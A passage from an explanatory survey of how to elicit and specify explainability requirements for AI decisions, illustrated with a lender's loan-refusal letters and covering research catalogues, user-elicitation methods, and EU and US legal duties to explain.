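The model's most debatable claim is that explanations satisfy interests in general through understanding. A lender that wants applicants to accept its decisions might achieve this with a letter that they find reassuring but can't follow. Langer and colleagues would presumably not count that as a success, but their catalogue lists acceptance as an interest in its own right.

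### Twenty-nine interests, mostly untested

To compile the catalogue, Langer and colleagues ran a term search and found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that claim explainability is indispensable for satisfying some interest. They extracted 29 interests, such as acceptance and verification, described each briefly, and assigned it to one or more of five stakeholder classes. They also sorted the sources for each interest by whether anyone had tested the claim and what the test had found.

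| Stakeholder class | Interests assigned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 14 | Usability, trust, autonomy, privacy |
| Developers | 9 | Accuracy, finding bugs, verification |
| Regulators | 9 | Accountability, transparency, fairness |
| Deployers | 5 | Acceptance, legal compliance, safety |
| Affected parties | 4 | Fairness, informed consent, morality and ethics, security |

Some interests belong to several classes, and security belongs to all of them. Loan officers count as users here and loan applicants as affected parties, the class with the shortest list. Applicants need the money, so they probably don't have fewer interests in the decision than the officers who process it. The imbalance more likely comes from the source papers and how their interests were sorted. Where a paper didn't say whose interest it was discussing, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a class themselves, mostly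 by what they describe as common sense. They also warn that their stakeholder classes come mainly from computer science and may leave people out.

Many papers name a need without testing whether explanations meet it. Trust has the most sources, with 78, but 67 of them did not test whether explanations help people trust a system appropriately. Of the 11 that did, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. For fairness, 31 of 34 sources did not investigate the question empirically. A team that ranked needs by how often papers mention them would therefore put trust first, mostly because researchers have repeated a plausible idea.

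### Three entries for the applicant

Suppose the lender takes fairness, informed consent and privacy from the catalogue and writes a candidate requirement for each.

| Catalogue entry | Candidate requirement | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A refused applicant can judge from the letter whether the lender treated her fairly. | Which kind of fairness, and what she would need to see to judge it |
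| Informed consent | Before applying, an applicant can say which facts the model will use and how the score leads to a decision. | Whether she can consent in any real sense if every lender scores its applicants |
| Privacy | An applicant can say who sees her income and debts and what else the lender does with the figures. | Whether this is an applicant's interest at all, since the catalogue assigns it only to users |

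The catalogue describes the fairness entry as "Assess and increase a system's (actual) fairness", which could mean several things. Langer and colleagues suggest that affected parties will care more about individual fairness, which calls for explanations of single decisions, while regulators may take a broader view. On one reading, the loan formula is fair to individuals because it gives the same score to any two people with the same figures. But a 23-year-old might object that hardly anyone her age could have spent ten years in a job. To pursue that complaint, she would need refusal rates by age, which an explanation of her own score wouldn't contain.

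Informed consent is the most useful of the three because it requires an explanation before the applicant submits her application. She complained after the refusal, and a team that worked only from her complaint would have concentrated on the refusal letter. The catalogue lists only three sources for this entry, and none of them tested it.

The privacy entry shows how assigning needs to groups can go wrong. A loan applicant has an obvious interest in privacy because she hands over her salary details, but a lender that read only the entries for affected parties would miss it.

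None of the candidate requirements is ready for use, because the literature doesn't settle how much detail an explanation should give, how many applicants have to understand it, or how the lender would find out whether they do.

The catalogue also has no entry for what the applicant could do to get approved next time, which may well be her first question. The closest entries are usefulness and controllability, both of which it assigns to users. Langer and colleagues say readers can extend their list, but the omission is surprising in a catalogue built from more than 100 publications.

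### What two financial companies added

A later list barely includes this need. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviews studies that tested explanations on people. The search returned 3,103 papers, 1,655 of them unique, and screening reduced these to 73. Each study compared at least two conditions, such as a system with and without explanations. The reviewers collected every property that the researchers had measured and treated these as the components of a meaningful explanation.

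Of the 30 requirements compiled from published research, 11 concern the quality of the explanation in its context, such as whether it is compact, sufficient or actionable. Another 17 concern how it contributes to people's interactions with the system, including whether they find the system more predictable, honest or benevolent. The other two are whether people perform better at their task and whether they discover anything new.

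This is a better foundation than untested claims, because each component has been studied at least once. But a study only shows that researchers thought a property was worth measuring, and users may not need it. The search may also have tilted the results toward understanding and trustworthiness, which feature prominently on the list. To find studies with users, the reviewers looked for abstracts containing "meaningful", "understandable", "interpretable" or words beginning with "trust".

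The list also mixes properties of explanations with the goals they serve. Compactness is a property of the letter that the lender can check by counting words, while better performance is a goal that a compact letter may or may not help anyone reach. Making the system seem benevolent is also a goal, but it is the lender's, and a flattering letter could achieve it. A team that copied all 30 components into a specification would first have to separate the properties from the goals. It would also find "understandable" and "easy to understand" listed separately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many of the constructs overlap, and only 19 of the 73 studies shared an evaluation framework with another study in the sample.

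To check the list against practice, Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, the same group, interviewed five people at each of two companies for *Identifying XAI User Needs*. One company lends to businesses, and its model estimates the chance of approving a request and shows the three factors that contributed most. The other uses a model to detect fraud in insurance claims, and that model shows the top five factors. The researchers didn't mention their list during the interviews so that it wouldn't influence the answers. Afterwards, they looked for needs that the literature had neglected.

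Kim and colleagues found that people at both a lender and a fraud-detection company wanted explanations that pointed to a next step, a property that only one of the 73 studies had measured. An engineer at the fraud-detection company said that claim investigators respond to a clear explanation with "okay, but what do you want me to do with this?" People at both companies also combined the model's output with other information about the case. Those at the fraud-detection company wanted a coherent story that connected the separate factors, which nobody at the lender asked for. Kim and colleagues suggest that approving credit mostly involves checking factors one by one, whereas a fraud investigator needs a plausible account of what happened.

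Ten interviews exposed a serious gap in 73 studies, which is a good reason to look beyond the literature. But the interviews don't show what a refused applicant needs, because the companies put forward all ten interviewees, and those at the fraud company were developers and consultants speaking on behalf of claim handlers. After an explanation, a loan officer might request another bank statement, while an applicant might pay off a debt or wait a year.

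Interviews like these can add needs to a list from the literature, but they can't justify removing any. Kim and colleagues point out that people may care about something and not mention it in an open conversation.

### Whether the explanation has to be true

A list of 30 components doesn't tell the lender which ones it can sacrifice when they conflict. Truth is the most important case, since a simple, satisfying letter may misdescribe the decision. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, approach this by sorting applications according to what they demand of an explanation. Their paper describes the field much as it stood several years earlier, so its complaints about what other researchers neglect may be out of date, but the scheme doesn't depend on them. It has three dimensions:

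- **Source** is where the explanatory information comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, like a letter that prints the terms of the formula. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from outside that process, for example from a second model that has only observed the first one's decisions.
- **Depth** is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers how the model used its inputs, such as the 0.05 points that each thousand euros of debt costs. A model explanation also covers how training data and background knowledge led to that weight.
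- **Scope** is what the explanation is about. A justification concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, and teaching concerns how the system behaves more generally. Sheh and Monteath count questions about how far an input must move to change the decision as teaching, so the applicant's counterfactual belongs there.

They then apply the scheme to two kinds of application. When a service robot does something surprising and its user wants to know why, they don't require an introspective explanation. It may even be better, they suggest, to choose an explanation the user will accept over the true one, provided it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. Forensic and compliance work needs an introspective explanation that also covers how the model came about, and it may call for either justification or teaching. (In that passage the paper swaps the labels for depth and scope, but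 the meaning is clear from the definitions.)

A lender could classify a refusal letter as a matter of customer experience or of compliance. The false letter that blames the applicant's debt fails as compliance, but it might pass as customer experience, because she sees only one decision and the explanation fits it. Sheh and Monteath don't say how to classify an application that is both. For the loan formula, choosing compliance takes almost no extra work, since the true explanation is already available. With a neural network, the lender would have a strong incentive to choose customer experience.

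### From 77 requirements to nine

Leue and colleagues leave less room for choice, because their requirements for self-explaining systems include correctness for every application. Their August 2026 set began as a much longer list in Leue (2025), *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, which gathered 77 requirements from the literature for systems that monitor their own behaviour, detect when somebody needs an explanation, and then build and deliver it. Leue marked 20 of them as optional.

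The reduced set has one general requirement, that the system be explainable, and nine more specific requirements under it. The system must be able to produce explanations, and members of the target group must be able to understand them. The explanations must have a comprehensible presentation and interpretable content. They must be correct, and also "good", which means both correct and measurably helpful. The system should be able to adapt their timing and scope. Developers must be able to model the people, the context, the system and the explanation.

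Leue and colleagues classed many published requirements as optional because a system can explain itself without meeting them, although meeting them might improve its explanations. The optional requirements in the thesis include most ways of adapting an explanation, such as changing its medium, length or style, and technical features such as producing several explanations at once. The reduced set treats several of these requirements as details of presentation and content. Since 57 of the 77 requirements were not optional, much of the rest of the reduction must have come from merging requirements and leaving out technical detail.

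Compiling requirements this way is sensible for drafting a general standard but risky for specifying a particular product. The optional requirements include the relevance of the information to the event in question, and contrast, which the applicant needs when she asks why the lender refused her instead of approving her. A lender that read "optional" as "unimportant" could drop both.

The checks on these requirements are weak. Leue compared the 77 with 21 requirements drawn from user stories about an example traffic management system, and found that each of the 21 matched at least one from the literature. He takes this as a sign that research is heading in the right direction, but he compiled both lists himself and had read the literature first. The 2026 paper uses two illustrative scenarios, one with a passenger whose self-driving car changes route and one with an emergency driver approaching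 a junction. Leue and colleagues conclude that the scenarios confirm their requirements, but the road users are fictional, so no real road user had the chance to object. They concede that they looked at few cases and did not search the literature systematically.

### Lists that few projects have tried

Other proposals have also had little testing in real projects. *Candidate Solutions for Defining Explainability Requirements of AI Systems* (2024) reviews the approaches, frameworks and models that researchers have suggested, and identifies 30 practices that support the development of explainable systems. It finds that most of the proposed solutions had not been evaluated in a real project. Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto (2026), in *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems*, also find that most approaches are still conceptual. They are developing their own process to address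 this, and so far two specialists have assessed one part of it in an illustrative scenario.

Asking practitioners about the literature takes less work than checking it in a full project. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022) combines a review of 79 papers with interviews with 19 practitioners to identify six core activities, from defining a vision to evaluation. All 19 practitioners recommended developing explainable systems around their users, which the researchers had already assumed. Their agreement offers some reassurance that the activities make sense to people who build software, but it is much weaker evidence that following them leads to better explanations.

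So the lender has little reason to treat any published list as a specification, but a list can still be a very useful and inexpensive source of questions. The catalogue included consent and privacy, neither of which the applicant had mentioned. The lender can ask applicants about such entries, and it should also ask what they would do with the answer, a question the catalogue left out.

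## Asking users and other stakeholders

A lender can ask refused applicants what they need to understand, but people find the question hard to answer. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* reports that practitioners at Daimler Truck struggled to state explainability requirements in interviews and brainstorming sessions because they had no shared idea of what an explanation was. Their brainstorming drifted towards familiar properties of the system. Refused applicants are likely to find the word "explainability" even less helpful.

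### Questions that produce misleading answers

People who are asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because accepting one seems to have no downside. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "why-not mentality". But explanations can add to people's stress and mental load, and they can reduce trust by revealing flaws in a system that had seemed flawless. A lender that asked applicants about all 29 interests in Langer and colleagues' catalogue might get a yes to each, and then send a four-page letter that applicants are unlikely to read.

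Asking people an open question about what they would want explained causes hypothetical bias, because people are bad at judging what they would want in a situation they aren't in. Someone who has never been refused a loan, for example, has to imagine both the refusal and what would confuse them about it. Deters, Droste and Schneider, in *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, consider it unreasonable to ask future users where they will have trouble with a system that doesn't exist yet.

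One compromise is to ask open questions about something that has already happened. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked people to name the three programs they had used most recently, then asked what had frustrated or confused them about each and whether they had any questions about it. They deliberately asked whether *anything* had been confusing, because asking about confusing system behaviour would probably have produced more complaints about behaviour.

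For the loan, the wordings might look like this:

| Wording that invites a misleading answer | What goes wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you like the letter to explain how we calculated your score?" | Saying yes is free. | "The letter has room for one more sentence. What should it tell you?" |
| "If we refused your application, what would you want to know?" | She has to guess. | "Think back to the day our letter came. What did you do after reading it?" |
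| "Did the model's decision confuse you?" | She may not mention the website or the wording of the form. | "Did anything about applying confuse or annoy you?" |
| "Should lenders have to explain their decisions?" | She gives her opinion on a principle. | "What did you try to find out after the refusal, and where did you look?" |

The better wordings still depend on people's memory, and most only work with people who have been refused. A new lender could ask about refusals by other lenders.

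Another way to counter the why-not mentality is to make people do something to get an explanation. Deters and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they made explanations available at every point in a program and recorded which ones people requested. The researchers consider this method impractical for most software because somebody has to write all the explanations in advance. For a loan formula with three inputs, though, a dozen short texts might be enough.

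### Trying to detect needs from body signals

Deters, Droste and Schneider tried to avoid the biases by measuring people's physical reactions. Nine people wore a biometric watch while they worked through tasks in Microsoft Excel, three of which were meant to make them need an explanation. The researchers looked through screen recordings for signs of confusion, such as long pauses, and compared these moments with the data from the watch.

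Rotating text by 45 degrees confused five of the nine participants, and a chart that came out differently from the one in the instructions confused seven. In the last of the three tasks, the instructions told participants how to create a pivot table but not what a pivot table was. Participants could finish without knowing what the term meant, and the recordings showed no sign that anyone needed an explanation. People may need an unfamiliar word explained only when they have to understand it to complete a task.

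Skin conductance, which rises with stress, was the best signal. It peaked during only five of the 12 moments of need, and four participants had no peaks. Of the 19 peaks, 13 came at a moment of need. Blood volume pulse detected seven of the 12 moments, but 73% of its 112 alarms were false. Heart rate and skin temperature did not help identify these moments.

The researchers called these results promising, but Deters and colleagues concluded in 2025 that needs could not yet be detected reliably from biometric data. Better sensors would not fully solve the lender's problem, because a refusal upsets even an applicant who understands it.

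Behaviour may be a better guide to when people need explanations. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people what they had done when they needed an explanation, and compiled a catalogue of 17 behaviours and eight system events that software could record. For example, one wrong password may be a typing error, but several suggest that the user needs help. The catalogue is based on people's recollections, so developers still have to check it against real use. Researchers can also watch people at work, as Sporsem and colleagues did in a hospital.

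### What people ask about everyday software

Interviewers often bring a checklist of the kinds of things people might want explained. The most widely used in this line of research is a taxonomy by Droste and colleagues, who collected answers from 84 people about 252 uses of software. Three researchers labelled the answers that stated or implied a need for explanation, and they mostly agreed with one another on the labels. They found 315 needs and built five categories from them.

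| Category | Needs | Share | What a loan applicant might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 159 | 50.5% | How do I correct my income after sending the form? |
| System behaviour | 95 | 30.2% | Why did you turn me down? |
| Domain knowledge | 27 | 8.6% | Does "debt" include my student loan? |
| Privacy and security | 23 | 7.3% | Who can see my salary? |
| User interface | 11 | 3.5% | Why has the upload button moved? |

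Only 15 of the 315 needs concerned an algorithm or its output, which is what most research on explaining AI is about. But the respondents mostly described programs such as messengers, email and office software, which rarely make decisions as important as refusing a loan. The shares also vary by type of software, with interaction accounting for 75% of the needs in productivity and creative software but 39.5% in entertainment and educational software. The lender can therefore use the categories to check for needs it has missed, but it shouldn't use the percentages to decide which needs matter most.

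### Interviews, focus groups and surveys

Interviews suit systems whose users have different roles, and the interviewer can clear up misunderstandings immediately. The lender could interview applicants, loan officers and its own developers separately, and ask lawyers the legal questions. Focus groups bring several people together with a moderator, which helps when they have to settle a disagreement, such as how much a refusal letter should reveal. *Toward Stakeholder Driven Explainability for Ethically Constrained Physical AI* (2026) draws on five focus groups in which 20 people in four stakeholder roles were given scenarios to discuss. Scenarios help a group get started but reintroduce hypothetical bias. Refused applicants may also be reluctant to discuss their debts in front of strangers.

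Surveys reach many people cheaply, but researchers can't easily follow up on a vague answer, so whoever writes the questions needs to know the system fairly well already.

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements*, compared all three methods at a large German IT consulting company, where employees used a web-based tool for personnel management. They held two focus groups of six people each, interviewed 18 people and received 188 valid answers to an online survey. Participants described how they used the software, tried it for three minutes, heard a short introduction to explainability and then said what they needed explained.

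The researchers also varied when they introduced Droste and colleagues' taxonomy. One focus group and nine interviewees had it from the start. The other focus group, the other nine interviewees and everyone in the survey answered first without it, then saw it and could add more needs. The table counts each need once per method and condition, however many people mentioned it.

| Method | Taxonomy | People | Distinct needs | Needs per person | Total time | Needs per hour |
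|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | None | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 7 h 34 min | 12.7 |
| Interviews | Early | 9 | 105 | 11.7 | 10 h 21 min | 10.1 |
| Interviews | Late | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11 h 35 min | 11.5 |
| Focus group | None | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 3 h 13 min | 5.9 |
| Focus group | Early | 6 | 23 | 3.8 | 6 h 20 min | 3.6 |
| Focus group | Late | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 6 h 4 min | 4.5 |
| Survey | None | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 35 h 25 min | 9.2 |
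| Survey | Late | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 39 h 1 min | 9.3 |

The hourly rates are the number of distinct needs divided by the total time. The paper prints them as if they were hours and minutes, so 12.7 appears as 12:42 in its table and as 12.42 in the text.

Interviews produced the most needs per person and per hour, and the survey found the most overall. The total time includes both the participants' time and the interviewer's or moderator's. Counting both makes sense for a company that pays its own employees to take part, but a lender interviewing applicants pays mainly for staff time, and a survey needs no interviewer. However, the survey's total time seems to cover only the 188 people with valid answers, although 895 people started it and 277 finished. It also leaves out the work of reading and sorting the answers.

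The advantage of introducing the taxonomy late is less certain than it looks. The "none" figures come from the first part of the same sessions as the "late" figures, so the late count could only be equal or higher. Comparing late with early is more informative. Interviews averaged 14.8 needs per person in the late group and 11.7 in the early group, but these were two different groups of nine people, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. It still seems sensible to start with open questions, because people can't un-see a list of categories. Showing the list afterwards can also bring up needs that people don't think to mention. None of the nine interviewees in the late group raised privacy or security before seeing the taxonomy, but they added three such needs afterwards.

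The focus groups' poor results are weak evidence against the method, since each condition had only one group. Members knew each other well in only one of the two groups, which could also have affected the discussion.

The larger problem is that counting needs doesn't measure how important they are. An interviewee who mentions 15 minor annoyances counts for more than one who explains the single thing that stops her from doing her job. The count also includes requests for missing features, which made up 16 of the 133 needs in the late interviews, even though the only possible explanation is that the feature doesn't exist.

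Obaidi and colleagues treat repeated answers in the survey as redundancy, and 23% of the needs the survey collected with the late taxonomy were repeats. But a lender deciding what to fix first would find it useful to know that 17 people had independently asked for the same thing, as happened with one need in the survey. Frequency is an imperfect measure of importance, but it's better than having no measure.

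The most useful finding may be how little the methods overlapped. With the late taxonomy, the nine interviewees raised 105 needs that appeared in neither the survey nor the focus group. Only 25 needs appeared in both the interviews and the survey but not the focus group. One engineer did most of the sorting, and another might have matched more needs across the methods. Even so, it seems unlikely that any of the methods came close to finding all the needs.

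Obaidi and colleagues recommend combining interviews and surveys. The lender could interview about ten refused applicants, starting with open questions and introducing the taxonomy later, and then use a short survey to find out how many others have the same needs and what those unmet needs stop them from doing. The study can't show whether this would work as well for loans as for personnel software. Employees use the same tool repeatedly and have time to notice what confuses them, while most loan applicants see only one decision.

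### Asking before the software exists

A company can also ask people to read a description of what the software will do. Burgath and colleagues gave 12 use case tables to 13 employees of Avacon Netz. Each table set out step by step what the user and the system do in a task. Six tables described Microsoft Teams, and six described Envilio, a program for designing electrical grids that the company had recently introduced. The employees typed whatever they needed explained next to the relevant step.

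The employees noted 153 needs, or about 12 each in roughly 45 minutes, without an interviewer. Of these, 105 concerned Envilio and only 48 concerned Teams, although the Teams tables had more steps. The employees' greater familiarity with Teams may explain much of the difference. For the loan, one step might read "The system compares the score with 1.5." An applicant could ask where the 1.5 comes from, and the lender would learn of this question before anyone had written code.

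However, an empty box beside every step may encourage people to find something to put in it. Burgath and colleagues plan to check whether needs collected this way arise when people use the software. Their test also used existing programs, so it doesn't show how well the method works for a system readers have never seen.

### Turning answers into personas

A team that has collected answers from dozens of people may summarise the answers as personas, fictional characters that each represent a group of users. Ramos, Fonseca and Ponciano (2021), in *Modeling and Evaluating Personas with Software Explainability Requirements*, created five personas from a questionnaire answered by 61 people, most of them from laboratories and technology companies. The researchers rated each person as positive or negative on four points: what the person does with a program's recommendations, and what the person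 thinks, feels and says about explanations. They then grouped people with similar ratings and gave each persona the most common age, gender and education in its group. The largest group contained 34% of the respondents and the smallest 8%.

Sixty users each picked the persona most like themselves from a set of five and rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for similarity, empathy and likability. This isn't very strong support, since people should find the best match of five at least somewhat like them. A separate group of 38 people who work in design rated the quality of the whole set at 3.5.

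The scoring may also lead the descriptions to understate how much some personas care about explanations. For three of the four points, Ramos and colleagues take two statements that they consider contradictory, subtract the answer to one from the answer to the other on a scale of 1 to 5, and count a result of at least 2.5 as positive. But the two statements about feelings both favour explanations. In one, the person feels more confident when software explains a recommendation, and in the other, the person feels confused when it doesn't. Unless Ramos and colleagues reversed one of the scales without mentioning it, somebody who strongly agrees with both scores 5 − 5 = 0, and so counts as a person whose decisions a good explanation doesn't change.

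Statements like these also invite the why-not mentality, because agreeing that explanations are helpful costs the respondent nothing.

Personas can still remind designers that users differ. *Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (2025) identifies five personas among 40 German dairy farmers, some of whom wanted little detail while others wanted full transparency. Their preferences correlated with age, experience with technology and confidence with digital systems. After a similar study of applicants, the lender might put a short explanation in the letter and a longer one on its website, but it would still have to find out what each should contain.

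### Mining reviews and complaints

People also complain about software without being asked. App reviews are a convenient source of these complaints because they are public, plentiful and about software the reviewer has used. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) read 1,730 reviews of eight apps and marked those that expressed a need for explanation. They then tested several ways to find such reviews automatically. The best classifier achieved an F-score of 86% on 486 reviews of four other apps. The F-score combines the share of flagged reviews that do express a need with the share of all such reviews that the classifier finds.

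Finding a relevant review is only the start. At a company that makes navigation apps, *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025) describes a process with several more steps:

1. Collect reviews from the app stores.
2. Use a filter or a requirements engineer to pick out the ones that express a need for explanation.
3. Separate explicit questions from needs that the reviewer only implies.
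4. Assign each need to a category in the taxonomy, first with a filter for words and phrases and then with an engineer's check.
5. Find out who in the company can provide the answer.

The lender could do the same with its complaint letters. A simple filter would probably catch "Why did you turn me down?" but miss "I have never missed a payment in my life", so a person should check at least a sample of the complaints it rejects.

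Mining reviews suits products that already have many users and steady feedback. It is less suitable for finding out what a typical user needs, because, as Droste and colleagues point out, few people write a review unless something has seriously frustrated them. Applicants who misunderstood their refusal letter but found it convincing wouldn't complain. The false letter that blamed the applicant's debt could therefore draw fewer complaints than an honest but confusing one.

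### Letting a language model write the requirements

A language model can turn user reviews into draft requirements. The July 2025 study *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* tested this with 58 reviews of the Spotify app. ChatGPT 3.5 first summarised each review without its emotional content, then wrote a requirement beginning "The system must explain" and an explanation to meet it. Four requirements engineers from an industrial automation company wrote their own versions of the requirements and explanations.

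Eight other engineers from the company compared the requirements without knowing their source. They chose the human version 296 times and ChatGPT's 168 times, most often citing relevance and correctness. Fourteen users compared the explanations in the same way and were more evenly divided, choosing the human version 447 times and ChatGPT's 365 times.

Users preferred the human-written explanations overall. The machine-written ones got 45% of the votes, and the study's abstract says they were "frequently preferred for their clarity and style", but users gave much the same reasons for choosing either version. Users also disagreed with each other a great deal, and neither version had a clear majority for 31 of the 58 reviews.

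ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, so its results are probably a poor guide to how well current models would write. Choosing a replacement may take some testing, because Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* that no single model was consistently best across the requirements tasks they tried. But a model that writes better would still lack some of the necessary information. ChatGPT saw only the review, which doesn't say how Spotify works inside, and the engineers who wrote the human versions had never worked on the app either. Users who judged an explanation correct usually meant that it sounded correct to them. The same test could favour a false but plausible refusal letter.

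The researchers also timed the eight engineers as they wrote requirements with and without the tool. The tool roughly halved the time needed for four reviews, from more than five and a half minutes to about three. All eight said they were confident or very confident in the tool's requirements, while six said the same of those they had written by hand. Yet in the blind comparison, the same engineers had favoured human-written requirements by nearly two to one. A lender that uses a model for first drafts should therefore have someone who knows the loan formula check each draft against the original complaint.

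## Reading requirements out of law and regulators' guidance

A lender can ask applicants what they want explained, but a refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation and not mention that right in an interview because she has never heard of it. The lender has to look for such rights in legislation, court judgments and regulators' guidance, which rarely describe an explanation in enough detail for anyone to build it.

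### From a legal duty to a requirement

Lawmakers usually state a duty in general terms and leave companies to work out how to fulfil it. The lender can do this in five steps:

1. Find every duty that might apply, and check whether it covers this system and this decision.
2. Identify who owes the explanation and who can demand it.
3. Work out what the explanation should enable that person to do.
4. Establish whether the lender must explain one decision or the whole system, and when.
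5. Derive the properties the explanation needs, and record whether each comes from the law itself, from a court or regulator, or from the lender's own interpretation.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes a similar approach before scoring explanation methods. A legal expert sorted the Act's duties by whom they address and what they cover, and the team then marked properties such as faithfulness as mandatory, desirable or unspecified.

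### Four EU provisions and one refusal

If the applicant lives in the EU, four provisions could help her: two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law; one article of the new Consumer Credit Directive; and one article of the AI Act.

| Provision | When it applies | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The lender decided solely by automated means | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences for her |
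| GDPR, Article 22 | The lender decided solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects | A person's involvement, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing of personal data played a part in assessing her creditworthiness | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks, significance and effects |
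| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender relied on a system with a high-risk use on the act's list, and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling makes it harder for the lender to argue that the GDPR articles don't apply because a loan officer confirms each refusal. A lender whose officers nearly always follow the score should assume that both articles apply. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that the credit directive has a lower threshold for applying, because automated processing only has to be "involved". National laws implementing the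 directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

The AI Act is less certain to help her. Its requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them, to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so the lender should check its starting date separately. Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't cover credit scoring, because it applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. That seems correct for an ordinary consumer loan, but Article 86 might still apply where the credit directive doesn't, for example if the applicant is self-employed and wants the money for her business.

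Whether the AI Act applies also depends on how the lender arrived at its formula. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, note that the Act excludes systems that only execute rules that people defined. If an employee chose the three weights by hand, the formula may not count as AI. The GDPR and the credit directive have no such exception.

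### What "the logic involved" means

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. It mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, and recitals help people interpret a law but don't create duties. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) interprets the GDPR's articles as granting a right to information about automated decision-making, but no substantive right to a detailed explanation. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, think the GDPR always contained the right, since people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

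Courts also disagreed about what an explanation must contain. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights it used across all cases. In the SCHUFA case, the Court's legal adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, also wanted companies to give the reasons for a particular result.

The Court of Justice answered many of these questions on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Article 15 entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet that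 standard, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might.

A company also can't refuse just by claiming the details are trade secrets. It has to hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

Sheh and Monteath suggested that when an explanation is meant for customer experience, a story the user will accept might be preferable to the true one. The word "actually" means that a lender answering a request under Article 15 can't make that choice, even if the applicant might be satisfied by the false letter about her debt.

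### Turning the purpose into properties

The applicant's rights are supposed to let her check that the lender used her data correctly and lawfully, and contest the refusal if it didn't. To do that, she needs to see the facts the lender used and get a faithful explanation of her own case in words she can follow.

Suppose she has been in her job for 12 years, but the lender recorded two. With the correct figure she would have scored 1.8 and got the loan. She won't find the mistake if the lender tells her only that an income of 47.5 would have led to approval, but she probably will if it lists her income, debt and years in the job. Fresz and colleagues similarly argue that counterfactuals alone don't give people enough information to object, and recommend adding feature attributions. The Court seems more willing to accept a counterfactual on its own, but it said only that one might be enough.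 With a formula this simple, the lender has little reason not to provide both.

A first draft could read: "Within one month of a request, the lender must tell a refused applicant which figures it used, how each one affected her score, at least one change that would have led to approval, and how to ask a person to review the decision."

The one-month deadline comes from the GDPR, which allows extensions in some cases, and the review comes from both the GDPR and the credit directive. Listing the figures and their effects is an interpretation of "logic". The Court mentioned describing the change that would have led to approval as an option, and the lender has chosen to do so. If a later judgment changes one of these points, the lender will know which part to revise.

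The lender also has duties before anyone complains. Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell applicants about the logic of automated decisions when it collects their data, so the informed consent entry in Langer and colleagues' catalogue has some support in law. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) finds that earlier research on the right to an explanation had ignored Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems. This requirement is a good reason for the lender to decide how to explain refusals before choosing a model.

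Regulators' guidance adds some detail. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) summarises recommendations from the Article 29 Working Party, a former group of EU data protection authorities. Companies should tell people which categories of data they use, why those categories are relevant, how they build any profile, and how they use that profile to reach a decision. The advice about relevance would help a young applicant who objects to the points for years in the job, because the lender would have to explain how those years relate to repaying a loan.

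The group's example of a refused loan is less helpful. The group suggests telling the applicant that credit scoring helps the lender make fair and responsible decisions, and that the lender regularly tests its methods. A lender could put both statements in every letter without telling applicants anything about their own cases, although the group also expects the lender to explain the score and the rationale.

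### Reasons for refusal in the United States, model risk in Canada

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average 1.6 points for income, −0.4 for debt and 0.4 for years in the job, and the applicant has 1.2, −0.6 and 0.2. She is 0.4 points behind on income and 0.2 on each of the others, so the lender would name income as the main reason. It wouldn't have to tell her how much more she needed to earn. A lender can check whether it has met this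 requirement far more easily than whether it has provided "meaningful information", though the applicant may find the result less useful.

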